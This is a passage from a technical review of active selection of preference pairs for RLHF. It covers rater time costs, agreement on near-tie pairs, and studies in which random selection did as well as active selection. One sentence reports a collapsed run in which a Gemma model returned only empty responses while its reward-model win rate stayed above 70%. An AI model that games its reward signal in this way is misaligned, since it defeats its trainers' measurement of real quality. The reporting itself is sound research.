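But an algorithm that updates after every 64 labels has to wait for each batch. At the same pace, a batch takes about an hour of a 40-hour week, and the GPUs have no new labels to train on in the meantime. Reserving eight GPUs around the clock for eight weeks at $4 an hour each would cost about $43,000. This is more than the cost of the 20,000 labels, but much less than the $234,000 saved by not collecting the other 180,000. A developer could reduce the waiting by hiring more raters or using larger batches. Asghari and colleagues' simulated rater answered without such delays, so their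 experiments do not measure this cost.

Raters take much longer when asked for more than a choice. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute to judge each item, then about five more minutes to explain their reasoning.

### Rater agreement on difficult pairs

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain for a pair that a person finds easy to judge, like the answers "positive" and "Neutral" in the DeepMind example. Rules that favor small reward gaps are more likely to choose pairs on which people disagree.

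*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that such near ties are worth querying because their winner is still unclear. Its practical rule picks the pair with the largest value of

(uncertainty about the reward gap) − (estimated size of the gap).

The paper proves that this rule needs fewer labels in a simple case with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small reward gap of ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule based only on uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² labels to rank every pair correctly, because it keeps selecting pairs whose winner is already clear. The new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200.

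Most of that effort still goes to the near tie. With a gap of 0.1, raters choose the better response only 52.5% of the time, so a majority vote needs about 1,100 labels to be right 95% of the time. With a gap of 1, about 10 labels are enough. Under the theorem, a mistake on either pair counts equally, but a policy that gives the worse response in the near tie loses only 0.1 points of reward, so ranking every near tie correctly is probably a poor use of labels for training a policy.

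Experts often disagree even when the pairs they judge are not chosen for their difficulty. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians judged each of about 7,000 pairs of medical responses. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. In a study by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers agreed on 80% of 50 comparisons for ordinary requests but only 60% of 50 for summaries, where guessing would give about 50%.

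An AI judge can look much more reliable than this. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, an average of 92% of the judge's repeated votes on a pair matched its majority choice for ordinary requests, and 88% did for summaries. Repeating the question shows how stable the judge is, but a judge can consistently choose a response that people like less. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a dataset of preferences about responses to images and video, used human annotators partly because closely matched responses require subtle distinctions, and found that GPT-4o was significantly worse than human experts at comparing responses.

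None of these studies measured whether people take longer or disagree more on actively selected pairs than on random ones. We can work out how large such an effect would have to be to cancel a saving:

- **Time:** If selection reduces the number of labels by a third but each one takes 1.5 times as long, raters spend the same total time.
- **Accuracy:** The number of labels needed to average out errors grows roughly as 1/(2a − 1)², where a is the chance that a label is correct. If accuracy falls from 75% to 65%, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels, which would cancel a saving of up to 64%.

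Simulated raters that draw noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model account for disagreement on near ties, but not for extra time or for mistakes caused by unfamiliar material. A tenfold saving would outweigh either effect, but many of the smaller savings reported for active selection might not.

### Studies in which random selection did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports the most direct negative result for preference training. It compared random and active selection in online DPO, using the same number of labels for each. The starting models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, each setting used 10,000 training examples, and the researchers repeated nearly every run with three random seeds. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general requests.

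Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. It did better in all six comparisons that used judges from the GPT-5 family, which were probably the most capable judges in the study. The table shows those six results, and its last two columns give the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Task and judge | Starting model | Random, win rate | Active, win rate | Random, accuracy | Active, accuracy |
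|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| General, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| General, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1% | 51.6% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| General, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5 7B | 53.4% | 49.1% | +0.3 | 0.0 |

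With GPT-5 as the judge, active selection left the model no better than before preference training. The researchers suggest that samples from a capable model are already varied and relevant, so choosing among them adds little. But they tested only one selection rule, and other groups had already found that that rule did poorly on some models. The result does not rule out a benefit from rules based on disagreement within an ensemble, which did well in Google DeepMind's experiments.

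However, such rules did worse than random selection when Melikidze and colleagues used them with DPO, which seems to benefit more from pairs with a clear difference in quality. Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to perform more alike on noisy datasets and with larger models, and this is how they explain the disappearance of ActiveDPO's lead in one of their tests.

*Learn More with Less* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar negative result outside preference training. The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and used a program to check the answers. Each selection method chose 10% of the problems, and they repeated each experiment five times. Random selection reached 31.0% accuracy. Choosing the problems on which the model was least confident gave 30.8%, and two methods designed to select varied problems gave 31.1% and 30.4%. Training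 on all the problems gave 33.2%.

Yi and colleagues attributed the failure to large, unstable updates, which occurred when the model had assigned low probability to a correct answer. Their method prioritizes problems on which the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. It beat random selection and matched training on the full dataset with 30% of the data. However, choosing a problem requires knowing which answers are correct, so the method reduces the amount of training but not the number of problems that someone must first solve.

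### Effects on other abilities

Active selection sometimes protected models from losing other abilities. In the harmlessness tests in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Gemma's benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points with random selection when the judge was Beaver, a safety reward model, and by 12.4 points when the judge was DeBERTa. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point in both cases. The researchers attribute the difference to occasional collapsed runs under random selection.

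In one collapse, with Gemma and Beaver, the model was returning only empty responses by step 500, while its win rate was above 70%.

Active selection did not reliably preserve accuracy. On general requests with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. When a stronger reward model was the judge, Qwen and Gemma lost more than 9 points with either method. With GPT-5-mini on harmlessness, active selection preserved accuracy slightly better, but its win rates were 3 to 19 points lower, so it may simply have changed the models less.

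The evidence for optimistic exploration is weaker. XPO scored 3 points higher than plain iterative DPO on grade-school mathematics, but the two methods scored within 1 point of each other on four other academic tests.
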